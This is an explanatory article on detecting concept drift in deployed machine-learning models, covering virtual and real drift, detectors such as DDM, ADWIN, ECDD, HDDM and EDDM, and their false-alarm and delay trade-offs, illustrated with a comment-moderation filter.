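# Concept drift detection in deployed machine learning and what it fails to notice

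## What can change after deployment, and what a monitor can observe

Concept drift is a change over time in the data that a deployed machine-learning model receives, or in the relation between those data and the right answers. Such a model learns from past inputs paired with labels, then predicts labels for new inputs. Prices, slang, sensors and customers keep changing after the training data end, so a rule that fitted last year's examples may fit this year's badly. Engineers therefore attach monitors to deployed models. One kind, a drift detector, reads the incoming data and raises an alarm when a statistical test suggests that their distribution has changed.

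*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) cites two early bodies of work on concept drift. *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data* (Schlimmer and Granger, 1986) uses weather forecasting as one example. Low pressure and high wind only sometimes bring rain, so any forecasting rule will sometimes fail. After a volcanic eruption, though, signs that used to predict rain may stop predicting it altogether. When a learner makes a wrong prediction, it has to work out whether the error is an ordinary exception (noise) or the start of a lasting change. In an experiment in *Beyond incremental processing* (1986), Schlimmer and Granger changed the definition of a concept twice while their program, STAGGER, was learning it, for instance from "small or circular" to "blue or green". Performance fell immediately after each change and recovered as the program built a new description.

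Widmer and Kubat, in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, attributed such changes to a hidden context, meaning relevant information that the learner cannot see. For example, "mild weather" means one thing in Siberia and another in Central Africa, and a learner that sees only the temperature cannot tell which place it is in. When the context changes, the right answer for the same visible input changes too. Their programs kept a window of recent examples and dropped old ones faster when accuracy fell sharply.

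### One comment, from arrival to log

Suppose a news site runs a filter that flags readers' comments for removal. A policy team decides what should be flagged. Moderators read each comment and label it "flag" or "leave", and the filter was trained on their past decisions. Its output differs from the moderators' labels on 5% of comments.

The comments form a data stream, meaning that they arrive one after another with no fixed end. The input, X, is a comment's text together with whatever else the system stores about it, such as the age of the account. Suppose the filter predicts "leave" for one comment, and a moderator later reads it and enters "flag". The moderator's entry is the recorded label, Y. Because the prediction and the label differ, the system records a 1; if they had matched, it would have recorded a 0. These ones and zeros form the error stream, and in an ordinary week about one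 entry in twenty is a 1.

Gama and colleagues describe the same cycle in general terms as predict, diagnose and update, where the update step may use the new input and its label to adjust the model. Widmer and Kubat assumed that the correct label arrives immediately after each prediction, but many real systems get it late, for only some cases, or never. For now, this section assumes that the moderators read every comment soon after it appears.

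### Two ways for the data to change

Write P(X, Y) for the probability of meeting input X together with label Y. Concept drift between two moments means that this joint distribution differs between them for at least some X. The joint distribution has two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X) is the mix of inputs, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each label for a given input. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) sorts drift by source, which may be a change in P(X) alone, in P(Y|X) alone, or in both. A change in P(X) alone is called virtual drift. Any change in P(Y|X) is called real drift, whether or not P(X) also changes.

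To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose X records only whether a comment contains a link. 20% of comments do, and the filter flags exactly those. Moderators flag 85% of the comments with a link and 2.5% of the rest. The filter is therefore wrong on 15% of the first group and 2.5% of the second, so its overall error rate is 0.20 × 15% + 0.80 × 2.5% = 5%. The table changes one or two of these numbers at a time.

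| Situation | Share of comments with a link | Moderators flag, with link | Moderators flag, without link | Filter's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 85% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Virtual drift: more links | 40% | 85% | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| Real drift: moderators tolerate most links | 20% | 30% | 2.5% | 16% |
| Real drift with offsetting effects | 20% | 90% | 3.75% | 5% |

When links become more common, the error rate rises by half although moderators treat every kind of comment exactly as before, so a higher error rate does not prove real drift. When moderators come to tolerate most links, the best rule for a comment with a link switches from "flag" to "leave", and the filter is out of date even though the comments look the same. In the last row, moderators have become stricter with both groups, so P(Y|X) has changed, but the total error rate has not, because the filter now makes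 fewer mistakes on links and more on everything else. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) make the general point in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* that a monitor that tracks a model's losses can detect only changes that affect those losses, and that the connection between loss and real drift depends heavily on the model.

Whether such a change matters depends on the monitor's purpose. Gama and colleagues want to keep predictions accurate, and for that purpose only a change that affects the prediction decision calls for adaptation. In the last row, the filter's rule is still the best one available, since moderators flag most comments with links and few without. Someone who wants to know whether the moderators' practice has changed would still want the alarm.

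Gama and colleagues illustrate the kinds of change with a reader who follows property news while looking for an apartment. If the news site gets a new editor, the writing style changes but the reader's interests stay the same. If a crisis leads to more articles about houses and fewer about holiday homes, relevant articles become more common. The relevance of a given article changes only when the reader buys a home and starts looking for a holiday destination.

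Terminology in the literature is inconsistent. Gama and colleagues list several incompatible meanings that earlier writers gave to "virtual drift". They use "population drift" for the change of editor, but a table in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists it as a name for real drift. Hinder and colleagues note that some writers reserve "concept drift" for real drift and call the other kind "data drift".

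Drift in practice can also be hard to classify as real or virtual, because a single cause can produce both. During holiday shopping in December, large purchases become more common, which changes P(X), and a large purchase becomes weaker evidence of fraud, which changes P(Y|X). *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) gives card fraud as an example of mixed drift, but it treats holiday shopping as the real part and fraudsters' new tactics as the virtual part.

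### The pace of change

Drift also varies in how it unfolds. Sudden drift replaces one distribution with another at a single point, for example, when a chemical plant swaps a sensor for one with a different calibration. Incremental drift passes through many intermediate states, as when a sensor wears out and its readings become a little less accurate each month. In gradual drift, the old and new distributions alternate without intermediate states, and the new one takes a growing share. The property reader who has begun to think about holidays may look at holiday homes on one day in ten, then on five days in ten, and still go back to apartments in between. In recurring drift, an earlier distribution returns, as with seasonal patterns in shopping and heating.

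*Incremental* and *gradual* drift are easy to confuse because the words are near synonyms in ordinary English. According to *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020), both concepts remain distinct and stationary during gradual drift, and only the probability of drawing an example from each one changes. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) makes the same distinction using structural causal models, which are sets of equations for how the data come about. Under incremental drift, the parameters of one or more equations shift slightly at each step, while under gradual drift two complete models coexist. Some writers instead treat incremental drift as a subtype of gradual drift, and Khan and Sadaoui classify slowly degrading machinery as gradual drift, although Gama and colleagues use a worn sensor as their example of incremental drift.

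*Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) points out that the usual informal definitions of "sudden" drift assume a stable period before and after the change. Without that assumption, a run of small sudden changes is hard to tell apart from one long slow change. Categories such as "sudden" describe simple test cases well, but a live stream may show several kinds of drift at once, which Gama and colleagues say is common in practice.

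A single odd example, such as one comment in a language new to the filter, is an outlier rather than drift and is no reason to change the model. But a monitor cannot observe the distribution directly, so it must infer from the examples in its window whether the distribution has changed.

### The answer that is not in the log

By the end of the day, the comment filter's log holds the input, prediction, recorded label and error for each comment. Every drift detector uses one or more of these. DDM and ADWIN, two of the best-known detectors, typically monitor the error stream. Others monitor only the inputs, so they need no labels.

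The log does not include the policy team's own answer. For any comment, the intended target, Y\*, is the decision the team would now want. It often matches the moderator's entry, Y, since the moderators are trying to apply the team's policy. But a moderator may misread a rule, work from last month's guidance, or meet a comment that the written policy does not cover. To enter Y\* in the log, the team would have to judge each comment itself, which is the work the moderators and the filter are there to save. In many cases the team makes no explicit judgment until someone shows it the comment and asks.

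Drift researchers have mostly not needed the distinction. Schlimmer and Granger's program received examples already sorted into positive and negative, and they remarked that all systems that learn from examples share this assumption. Gama and colleagues use the term "true label". In their chemical-plant example, the label is the quality of the product, which a careful measurement may settle, but whether a comment is abusive depends on what someone has decided to count as abuse.

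The 5% error rate measures how often the filter disagrees with Y, and it only loosely limits how often the filter disagrees with Y\*. Suppose the moderators' labels differ from what the policy team wants on 3% of comments. Because there are only two possible labels, the filter disagrees with the team exactly when either the filter disagrees with the moderator or the moderator disagrees with the team, but not both. If the moderators' mistakes all fall on comments where the filter disagreed with them, the filter was right on those comments, and it disagrees with the team on just 2% of all comments. If none of them do, it disagrees with the team on 8%. The log is identical in both cases, and it does not contain the 3% figure.

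Y\* can also change. In Widmer and Kubat's account, a change in hidden context reaches the learner because the correct answers change with it. But a policy team can change its mind without any change in what the moderators record. A later section discusses what detectors can pick up in that case.

### False alarms, missed changes and delay

Even when a change reaches the log, a detector can miss it or notice it late. Detection delay is the number of examples, or the time, between the change and the alarm. A detector can also raise a false alarm, when the distribution it monitors has not changed. Gama and colleagues recommend measuring false alarms on data known to contain no drift, and suggest reporting the average interval between them.

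The comment filter shows why these quantities trade off against each other. Suppose a simple detector counts the filter's errors in successive blocks of 1,000 comments. If the error rate is steady at 5% and errors occur independently, a block contains 50 errors on average, with a standard deviation of about seven. Now suppose the true rate rises to 7% at the start of a new block.

An alarm set to go off at more than 60 errors catches the rise in about 88% of blocks, so the average delay is a little over 1,100 comments. It also gives a false alarm in about one unchanged block in 15. On a site with 1,000 comments a day, staff would investigate a false alarm roughly twice a month, and they might well stop checking alarms. Raising the limit to 70 errors cuts false alarms to around one block in 400, but the chance of catching the rise in any one block falls to slightly less than half, and the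 average delay grows to about 2,100 comments. If the rise lasts for only two blocks, the 70-error limit misses it more than a quarter of the time, compared with less than 2% for the 60-error limit.

Larger blocks make detection more reliable but slower. With 4,000 comments to a block and the limit at 240 errors, false alarms occur in only about one block in 500, and a block at the new error rate sets off the alarm more than 99% of the time. But no alarm can come before the block is full, so even a very large jump in the error rate would go unreported for up to 4,000 comments. Widmer and Kubat faced the same tradeoff in choosing how many examples their learner should keep, because a narrow window holds too few for a stable description and a wide one slows the reaction to a change.

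More refined methods have the same trade-off in their settings. CUSUM, a test from 1954, adds up deviations and gives an alarm when the running sum passes a threshold. One parameter sets the size of deviation to tolerate, and another sets the threshold. Gama and colleagues note that a low tolerance brings faster detection but more false alarms. For the closely related Page-Hinkley test, a higher threshold brings fewer false alarms but may miss some changes. A better test or more data per hour can ease the trade-off, but the people who run the system still have to decide how many wasted investigations they will accept to learn of a real change a day earlier.

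## Detectors that use correct answers: DDM and ADWIN

Unlike the block counter in the previous section, DDM and ADWIN update their statistics after every example. Both use only the error stream, so an engineer can attach them to any classifier without knowing how it works. They need a recorded label for each prediction, and this section again assumes that each label arrives immediately.

### DDM step by step

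*Learning with Drift Detection* (Gama, Medas and colleagues, 2004) introduced DDM, the Drift Detection Method. It builds on a result from learning theory that a learner's error rate should fall as it receives more examples, as long as the distribution stays the same. A significant rise therefore suggests that the distribution has changed. DDM treats each prediction as a trial with some probability of error, like the toss of a biased coin, so a standard formula gives how much the observed error rate should vary by chance.

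Let i be the number of examples since the detector last started afresh. For each new example, DDM does the following:

1. It computes the running error rate, p_i, which is the number of errors so far divided by i.
2. It computes the standard deviation of that rate, s_i = sqrt(p_i(1 − p_i)/i).
3. If p_i + s_i is the lowest value so far, it stores the two numbers as p_min and s_min.
4. If p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2s_min, it enters a warning state and starts to keep the incoming examples. If the sum later drops back below this level, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm and carries on with the old model.
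5. If p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3s_min, it declares drift. The system trains a new model on the examples since the warning, and the detector starts again.

The comment filter makes 50 errors in its first 1,000 comments, so p is 5% and s is about 0.69 percentage points. If these are the stored minima, the warning level is about 6.4% and the drift level about 7.1%. If the filter then makes 15 errors in the next 100 comments, p rises to 5.9% and p + s to 6.6%, which is enough for a warning. Another 100 comments with 15 errors raise p + s to 7.4%, and DDM declares drift. The replacement filter then has fewer than 200 comments to learn from, which is very little for a text classifier.

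Gama, Medas and colleagues attach confidence levels of 95% and 99% to the two thresholds, but neither figure is a false-alarm rate. Because s_i also appears on the left of the inequality, DDM declares drift when the error rate exceeds the stored minimum by only about two standard deviations, not three. DDM also repeats the test after every example, and it compares the current rate with a past rate chosen for being low.

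Early in a stream, a single error moves the average a lot, so *skmultiflow.drift_detection.DDM*, in the open-source library scikit-multiflow, waits for at least 30 examples by default before it can report a change. Even 30 can be too few for an accurate model. A filter with a 5% error rate has about a one in five chance of classifying all of its first 30 comments correctly. Both stored minima are then zero, so both alarm levels are zero too, and the next mistake counts as drift.

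Retraining only on the examples since the warning makes sense if the older ones now have the wrong labels. But virtual drift can also raise the error rate while the old labels are still right. Whether the old examples do harm then depends on the type of model, according to *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning with Concept Drift* (2022). A change in the mix of inputs can by itself make a previously optimal model suboptimal if it is a support vector machine or a linear regression with squared error, but not if it is a decision tree or nearest-neighbor classifier, so those two don't need their training data cleared. DDM raises the same alarm and discards the old examples in all of these cases.

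### The 2004 tests

Gama, Medas and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial datasets, with 1,000 examples for each version of the concept and equal numbers of positive and negative examples. In one of them, SINE1, each input is a point in a square, and its label depends on which side of a sine curve it lies. After the change, the two labels swap. The researchers trained a perceptron (a simple linear classifier), a neural network and a decision tree with and without DDM, and compared the final error rates.

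| Dataset | Learner | Final error without detection | Final error with DDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SINE1 (labels swap) | Decision tree | 0.490 | 0.081 |
| SINE1 | Neural network | 0.489 | 0.019 |
| SINE1 | Perceptron | 0.126 | 0.115 |
| CIRCLES (gradual change) | Decision tree | 0.205 | 0.109 |
| SINIRREL2 (two irrelevant inputs added) | Perceptron | 0.281 | 0.281 |
| MIXED (numeric and true/false inputs) | Perceptron | 0.100 | 0.111 |
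| MIXED | Decision tree | 0.491 | 0.465 |

A decision tree that keeps all its SINE1 examples is learning from labels that contradict each other, so an error rate close to one half is expected. DDM removes most of the contradiction. The perceptron gained nothing on SINIRREL2 and did slightly worse with detection on MIXED and two other datasets, probably because it adjusts its one boundary with each new example and so already partly overwrites old rules. It also cannot draw a curved boundary, whatever its training data. On MIXED, the decision tree still had an error rate of 46.5% with detection, although the neural network's fell from 24.0% to 6.5%. The paper gives a single figure for each combination and no measure of spread, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

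The real dataset contains 45,312 half-hourly records from the electricity market of New South Wales, Australia, from May 1996 to December 1998. The task is to predict whether the price is above or below its average over the previous 24 hours. Tested on the last day, a decision tree trained on all earlier data had an error rate of 18.7%. Training on the last year alone gave 12.5%, and training on the 3,836 examples that DDM selected gave 10.4%. Gama, Medas and colleagues also used the test answers to find the best possible starting date for the training data, which nobody could do in practice, and did no better than 10.4%. For the last week, DDM's selection gave 19.9%, compared with 19.0% for the best starting date and 23.5% for all the data.

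These results are encouraging, but the one-day test had only 48 predictions, one per half hour. DDM's error rate of 10.4% is five mistakes, and the one-year rule's 12.5% is six. Nobody knows when drift occurred in the electricity data, or whether it occurred at all, so the experiment shows that DDM chose a useful stretch of training data but not that its alarms were correct. In a separate check for false alarms, DDM was run with a decision tree on census records from a single point in time, where the concept should be stable, and it never declared drift.

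### ADWIN step by step

DDM averages over everything since its last restart, so after a long stable period, new errors barely change the average. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà designed ADWIN (adaptive windowing) to adjust automatically how much past data it keeps. They described it in *Learning from Time-Changing Data with Adaptive Windowing* (2007), which first circulated as a preprint in 2006.

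ADWIN keeps a window, W, of the most recent values in the stream. When a new value arrives, ADWIN adds it to the window and considers every way of cutting the window into an older part, W0, and a newer part, W1. If the averages of the two parts differ by at least a threshold, ε_cut, for any cut, ADWIN drops values from the old end and tests again until no cut gives a difference that large. (The loop condition in the preprint's pseudocode appears to have the inequality the wrong way round, but the paper's text describes the rule given here.) ADWIN signals drift when the window shrinks, and the average of the remaining values is its current estimate of the error rate. Because only the size of the difference matters, ADWIN also responds to a fall in the error rate, whereas DDM responds only to a rise.

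The threshold depends on how much data lies on each side of the cut. Let n0 and n1 be the lengths of the two parts, let n = n0 + n1, and define

m = 1/(1/n0 + 1/n1).

This m is close to the length of the shorter part when the other is much longer. The user chooses a confidence parameter, δ, between 0 and 1. The rigorous form of the threshold is

ε_cut = sqrt( (1/(2m)) ln(4/δ′) ), with δ′ = δ/n.

ADWIN divides δ by n because it tests many cuts at once and so has many chances to find a large difference by luck. The formula uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to be from its expected value. Because the inequality holds for any such values, it has to allow for the largest possible variance, 0.25, while an error stream with 10% errors has a variance of only 0.09.

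For practical use, Bifet and Gavaldà therefore give a second form, based on the variance actually observed in the window, σ²:

ε_cut = sqrt( (2/m) σ² ln(2/δ′) ) + (2/(3m)) ln(2/δ′), with δ′ = δ/ln n.

The square-root term is a multiple of the standard deviation, as in DDM. The extra term raises the threshold when one part is too short for the normal approximation to be reliable. The version of ADWIN used in practice tests far fewer cuts, so the weaker correction, by ln n instead of n, suits it.

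Theorem 3.1 of the paper has two parts, and both apply at each time step:

1. If the true mean has been constant throughout the window, the probability that ADWIN shrinks the window at this step is at most δ.
2. If for some cut the true means of the two parts differ by more than 2ε_cut, then with probability at least 1 − δ ADWIN shrinks the window to W1 or to something shorter.

A nonzero true difference smaller than 2ε_cut may well produce a cut, but the theorem does not guarantee one. The theorem holds exactly for the rigorous threshold but only approximately for the variance form.

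Storing every value and testing every cut would be slow in a long stream, so ADWIN groups the values into buckets and keeps only summary figures for each, such as its length and total. The newest buckets hold one value each, and the sizes double for older ones, to two, four, eight and so on. When there are too many buckets of one size, ADWIN merges the two oldest into one of the next size. With at most five of each size, 90 buckets can cover more than 1.3 million values. ADWIN tests only the cuts between buckets, so both the memory and the number of tests grow with the logarithm of the window's length. It can therefore place cuts more precisely in recent history, where a new change will lie, than in older history.

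Bifet and Gavaldà illustrated the behavior with simulated streams. After a sudden change in the mean, ADWIN cut its window within 10 steps. When the mean changed slowly, ADWIN first cut it about 200 steps after the change began.

They also calculated that when the mean moves steadily by α per step, the window's length should be of the order of α^(−2/3). A short argument gives the same result. If the window has length n, the averages of its two halves differ by about αn/2, while the threshold shrinks roughly like 1/sqrt(n). The two are equal when n^(3/2) is proportional to 1/α, so n is proportional to α^(−2/3). If the slope becomes eight times as steep, ADWIN's window becomes a quarter as long, without the user having to specify the rate of change in advance.

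### What the false-alarm bound allows over a long run

The first part of the theorem limits the probability of a false alarm at each step to δ, so δ = 0.05 does not mean a 5% chance of a false alarm over a year. At that setting, the bound allows up to 500 false cuts on average in 10,000 examples from an unchanging stream. The real number should be much lower, since Hoeffding-type bounds are conservative and consecutive windows contain almost the same data, but the theorem does not establish how much lower.

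A user can get a guarantee for a whole run by dividing δ by the number of steps. For at most a 5% chance of any false cut in 10,000 steps, δ has to be 0.000005. Because the threshold depends on the logarithm of δ, this stricter setting increases the detection delay moderately, from about 180 examples to about 490 in the example below.

Other tests that run at every step have the same problem. Wang and Abraham (2015), in *Concept Drift Detection for Streaming Data*, note that a test with significance level ε, applied continuously to a stable stream, will give a false alarm about once every 1/ε steps. At a 1% level, that is about once every 100 examples.

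### When errors jump from 10% to 20%

Suppose a classifier's error rate has been 10% for some time and then jumps to 20%. To avoid simulating chance, assume that errors arrive in exactly the expected numbers. DDM uses its standard levels and ADWIN uses δ = 0.05. The table shows how many examples after the jump each detector needs to raise an alarm, rounded to the nearest ten.

| Stable examples before the jump | DDM | ADWIN, variance form | ADWIN, rigorous form |
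|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 240 | 230 | 1,580 |
| 10,000 | 640 | 180 | 730 |
| 100,000 | 1,940 | 180 | 800 |

After 1,000 stable examples, DDM's stored minima are p_min = 0.1 and s_min = 0.0095, so the drift level is 0.1285. If the next 240 examples contain 48 errors, the running rate rises to 148/1,240, or 11.9%, and adding s_i takes the sum just over the drift level. After 10,000 stable examples, s_min is only 0.003 and the drift level falls to 0.109, but the running rate also changes more slowly. At the same 20% error rate, 640 new examples raise it only from 10% to 10.6%.

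The drift level falls in proportion to 1/sqrt(i), while the weight of each new example in the average falls faster, in proportion to 1/i. The delay therefore grows roughly with the square root of the stable period, and for this jump it is around six times that square root once the history is long. The same jump takes longer to detect in a classifier that has worked well for a year than in one that went live last week.

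ADWIN compares the old part of its window with the new part, so the old examples do not dilute the new ones. With 230 new examples after 1,000 old ones, the two averages are 10% and 20%, and the threshold has just fallen below their difference of 0.1. A longer history helps a little, because it makes the old average more precise and lowers the variance of the whole window. Beyond 10,000 examples, more history adds almost nothing, and the delay depends on how quickly the new part collects enough examples for a reliable average.

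The rigorous form is much slower because it allows for a variance of 1/4, which this stream never reaches. Its delay even rises slightly as the number of stable examples grows from 10,000 to 100,000, because testing more cuts requires a stronger correction.

Results on real streams will vary around these figures, and ADWIN may need a few more examples when the jump falls inside a bucket. The theorem guarantees detection later than the table suggests. After 10,000 stable examples, the true difference of 0.1 exceeds 2ε_cut in the variance form only after about 630 new ones. The table does not rank DDM and ADWIN, because the two detectors are not set to the same false-alarm rate, but it does show why later designers tried to shorten DDM's memory. Khan and Sadaoui describe one such change, RDDM, which keeps DDM's two alarm levels but discards old examples when a concept has lasted a long time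 and recalculates the statistics from recent ones.

### Page-Hinkley, EWMA charts and HDDM

The Page-Hinkley test, like CUSUM, keeps a running sum of deviations. For each example, it takes the error value, subtracts the average error so far and the tolerance, and adds the result to the sum. The sum tends to fall while the error rate is steady and climb after the error rate rises. The test raises an alarm once the sum exceeds its lowest point by a set amount.

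Suppose the tolerance is 0.02 and the alarm threshold is 20. When the error rate jumps from 10% to 20%, each new example adds about 0.08 to the sum on average. If errors arrive at exactly the expected rate, the alarm comes after about 250 examples when 10,000 stable ones preceded the jump, and after about 300 when only 1,000 did. The delay is longer with a short history because the new errors raise the average that the test subtracts. A long stable period doesn't slow this test the way it slows DDM, but the user has to choose the tolerance and threshold without knowing how large the next change will be.

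An EWMA chart (for exponentially weighted moving average) gives recent errors more weight than old ones. Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, built a detector called ECDD on this idea. It keeps two estimates of the error rate. One is the plain average over the whole stream. The other, Z, moves a fraction λ of the way toward each new error value:

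Z_t = (1 − λ)Z_(t−1) + λX_t

X_t is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Ross and colleagues recommend λ = 0.2. ECDD raises an alarm when Z exceeds the plain average by more than L standard deviations of Z.

Their main contribution is the choice of L. They ask the user for an acceptable average number of examples between false alarms, then use simulations to find the L that produces it at each possible error rate. Fitted formulas store the results, so the detector can adjust L cheaply as its estimate of the error rate changes. For one false alarm per 400 examples and an error rate of 10%, the formula gives L of about 3.4. The standard deviation of Z is then 0.1, so the alarm level is about 0.44. Starting from Z = 0.1, three errors in a row are enough to cross it. (The formula printed for one false alarm per 1,000 examples gives a lower L, about 1.9, at the same error rate. Rarer alarms need a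 higher limit, so that line probably contains a misprint.)

Ross and colleagues explain the value of this control with a stream of 500 observations in which a detector reports five changes. All five may be false if the detector gives a false alarm about once every 100 observations, but most are probably real if it gives one every 5,000. With methods that lack such a setting, the user cannot tell how many of the reported changes are likely to be real. For one rival method in their tests, the same parameter values produced a false alarm every 600 observations on one artificial dataset and every 285 on another.

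The best false alarm rate depends on how often real changes occur. In one experiment, the labels of two overlapping groups of points swapped after 50 observations. A linear classifier with ECDD reached 63% accuracy when the detector allowed a false alarm every 100 observations, and 59% when it allowed one every 600. When the swap came after 200 observations, both settings reached 71%. The more sensitive detector still reacted faster, but it had more time before the swap to discard good training data after false alarms.

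HDDM doesn't treat the error rate as roughly normally distributed, as DDM does. In *Online and Non-Parametric Drift Detection Methods Based on Hoeffding's Bounds*, Frías-Blanco, Campo-Ávila and colleagues (2015) assume only that the values are independent and lie within fixed limits. One version of HDDM uses plain moving averages, which they consider better for abrupt changes, and another uses weighted averages for gradual ones. They prove in a supplement that when the newer values have no higher mean than the older ones, the probability of a false detection in a given comparison is at most the chosen level, α.

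That level is strict by default in scikit-multiflow, where *skmultiflow.drift_detection.HDDM_A* and *skmultiflow.drift_detection.HDDM_W* both use 0.001 for drift and 0.005 for a warning. Both can test for falls in the error rate as well as rises.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a wider margin than the normal approximation because it holds for any distribution. For an average of 1,000 values at the 0.001 level, it allows a chance deviation of 5.9 percentage points, while the normal approximation for a 10% error rate allows 2.9.

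Even this bound holds only if the values are independent, and errors often come in bursts. If a spammer posts the same message 40 times and the filter misses it every time, the log contains 40 errors from a single event, and any of these detectors may raise an alarm. EDDM, a variant of DDM for gradual change, measures the distance between errors, so a burst affects it directly. The next section covers how these detectors rank in tests.

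### Changes that leave the total error alone

*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptation with Hierarchical Hypothesis Testing* (2017) points out that DDM, ECDD and HDDM all monitor the overall error rate. ADWIN usually does too. Ross and colleagues concede that drift can leave this rate unchanged, but they set such cases aside as very rare and, since classification performance does not suffer, not very important.

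*Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) includes a proof that can be used to check the claim that drift rarely leaves the error rate unchanged. The proof assumes that the model and the mix of inputs stay fixed while the rule for the right answer changes. The error rate stays the same if the changes in error cancel out across all the inputs whose right answer has changed. With only two labels, the model's prediction on each of those inputs goes from correct to wrong or from wrong to correct, so the error rate stays the same exactly when the model was wrong on half of them before the change.

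This limits how much drift can stay hidden. If a comment filter has a 5% error rate, the right answer can change for at most 10% of comments without changing that rate. Most changes of that size would change it, because they would fall mainly on comments that the filter used to get right. Ross and colleagues are therefore likely to be right when the model is accurate and the change is large. For a model that is wrong 30% of the time, the limit is 60% of inputs.

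An unchanged error rate is weaker evidence that performance is unchanged, because it counts all mistakes equally. Wang and Abraham give the example of a factory whose classifier looks for defective products. Of 100 products, 20 are defective. At first the classifier catches 15 of them, misses 5 and wrongly flags 15 good products. Later it catches only 5, misses 15 and wrongly flags 5. It makes 20 mistakes both times, so DDM raises no alarm, although the share of defects caught has fallen from 75% to 25%.

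Their own detector, Linear Four Rates, monitors four figures at once: the shares of positive and of negative cases that the classifier labels correctly, and the shares of its positive and of its negative predictions that are correct. It compares a weighted average of recent results for each figure with limits obtained by simulation. It would detect the change in the factory and, given enough data, could also detect the effect of the stricter moderators from the previous section, who left the filter's total error at 5% but raised the share of its flags that they agreed with from 85% to 90%. However, running four tests instead of one can produce more false alarms. If each test gives one about every 10,000 examples, the four together may give one about every 2,500.

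Wang and Abraham overstate what the method can do when they claim it can detect every variant of concept drift. The four rates summarize how well predictions match labels over the whole stream, so they can stay the same while the underlying data change. Suppose half of the site's comments are about sport and half about politics. In both sections, the filter wrongly flags 3% of comments and misses another 2%. Later the figures for sport fall to 1.5% and 1%, and those for politics rise to 4.5% and 3%. Across the site, the filter still wrongly flags 3% and misses 2%. If moderators flag the same share of comments overall as before, all four rates stay the same, even though the filter now makes three times as many mistakes on politics comments as on sport comments.

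A separate detector for each section would find this. But the site's engineers would have to think of the division beforehand, and each detector would receive only half the comments, so it would take about twice as long to collect the same amount of evidence. Splitting the stream by topic, language and account age together soon leaves groups too small to monitor.

Lu, Lu and colleagues record more than whether a prediction was right by tracking 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. In one of their constructed examples, a model is wrong half the time in each of two windows, but it is nearly certain of every prediction in the earlier window and somewhat less certain in the later one. This changes the spread of the measure without changing the error rate. They prove that the measure can reveal drift that the error rate hides, but not that it always will. It still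 needs labels. Their detector searches over many ways of dividing the stream, and they acknowledge that its significance threshold limits false alarms for each comparison and not for the whole search.

None of these refinements helps with a model that was wrong from the start. Suppose a fault in the training data has made the filter disagree with the moderators on 30% of comments since launch. DDM's stored minimum and ECDD's long-run average both settle near 30%, and ADWIN finds no difference between parts of its window. Each detector bases its standard of normal performance on the stream itself, so it treats a constant error rate as normal. The remedy is to set a fixed limit before launch, such as disagreement with moderators on no more than 8% of comments.

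Even a fixed limit catches only mistakes that show up as disagreements with the labels. If the filter learned from moderators who misread a rule, and the same moderators now check its output, its decisions on those comments match the labels, and each one enters the error stream as a 0.

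## Gradual and recurring change, and how detectors do in tests

A slow change, unlike a sudden one, doesn't divide the data into a clean before and after. Suppose the comment filter's error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points with every 1,000 comments, going from 5% to 10% over 50,000 comments. If a detector compares each block of 1,000 comments with the block before it, the expected difference is 0.1 points, but the standard deviation from chance alone is about one point. The rise never stands out because the reference block already includes nearly all of it. Comparing each block with the first 1,000 comments after launch would work much better, because by the end the expected difference is five points, more than four times its standard deviation.

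DDM compares the current error rate with a stored minimum, but a slow decline can shift that minimum. If errors again arrive in exactly the expected numbers and the decline starts after 1,000 stable comments, p + s keeps falling for the next 2,800 comments, because s shrinks faster than p grows. DDM therefore keeps storing new minima while the filter gets worse. It declares drift about 21,000 comments into the decline, when the error rate has reached 7.1%. After a sudden jump from 5% to 10%, it would need about 390 comments.

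Retraining also works less well. Suppose the drift is gradual in the strict sense, with the new concept's share growing steadily over the 50,000 comments. That share rises from 27% to about 43% between DDM's warning and its alarm, so the replacement filter learns mostly from examples of the old concept.

### EDDM and the distance between errors

EDDM, the Early Drift Detection Method, dates from 2006. As Khan and Sadaoui describe it, this variant of DDM does the following at each error:

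1. It updates the average distance between errors, d, and the standard deviation of those distances, σ.
2. If d + 2σ is the highest value so far, it stores the two numbers as d_max and σ_max.
3. It computes the ratio (d + 2σ)/(d_max + 2σ_max).
4. It gives a warning if the ratio falls below 0.95 and declares drift if it falls below 0.90.

At a 5% error rate, the average distance is 20 comments and the standard deviation about 19.5, so d + 2σ is 59. The drift level is then about 53, which corresponds to an error rate of roughly 5.5%. The table shows how long each detector takes to raise an alarm during the slow decline described above.

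| Stable comments before the decline | DDM | EDDM |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 12,000 |
| 10,000 | 16,000 | 18,000 |

EDDM detects change faster than DDM after a short history because its threshold is a fixed fraction, whereas DDM allows a wide margin when it has little data, to avoid false alarms. After 1,000 comments, EDDM's average rests on about 50 distances and has a standard error of 14%, so a fall of 10% could easily be chance. Khan and Sadaoui recommend EDDM for gradual change at a moderate pace and DDM for sudden change, and warn that noise makes EDDM prone to false alarms. EDDM loses its advantage with a long history because its averages, like DDM's, go back to the last restart.

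### When an old concept returns

Training a new model after every alarm wastes what earlier models learned if the stream has returned to an earlier state. A news site could store the filter it used during one election campaign and reuse it during the next. A system that does this automatically has to recognize that the old concept has returned.

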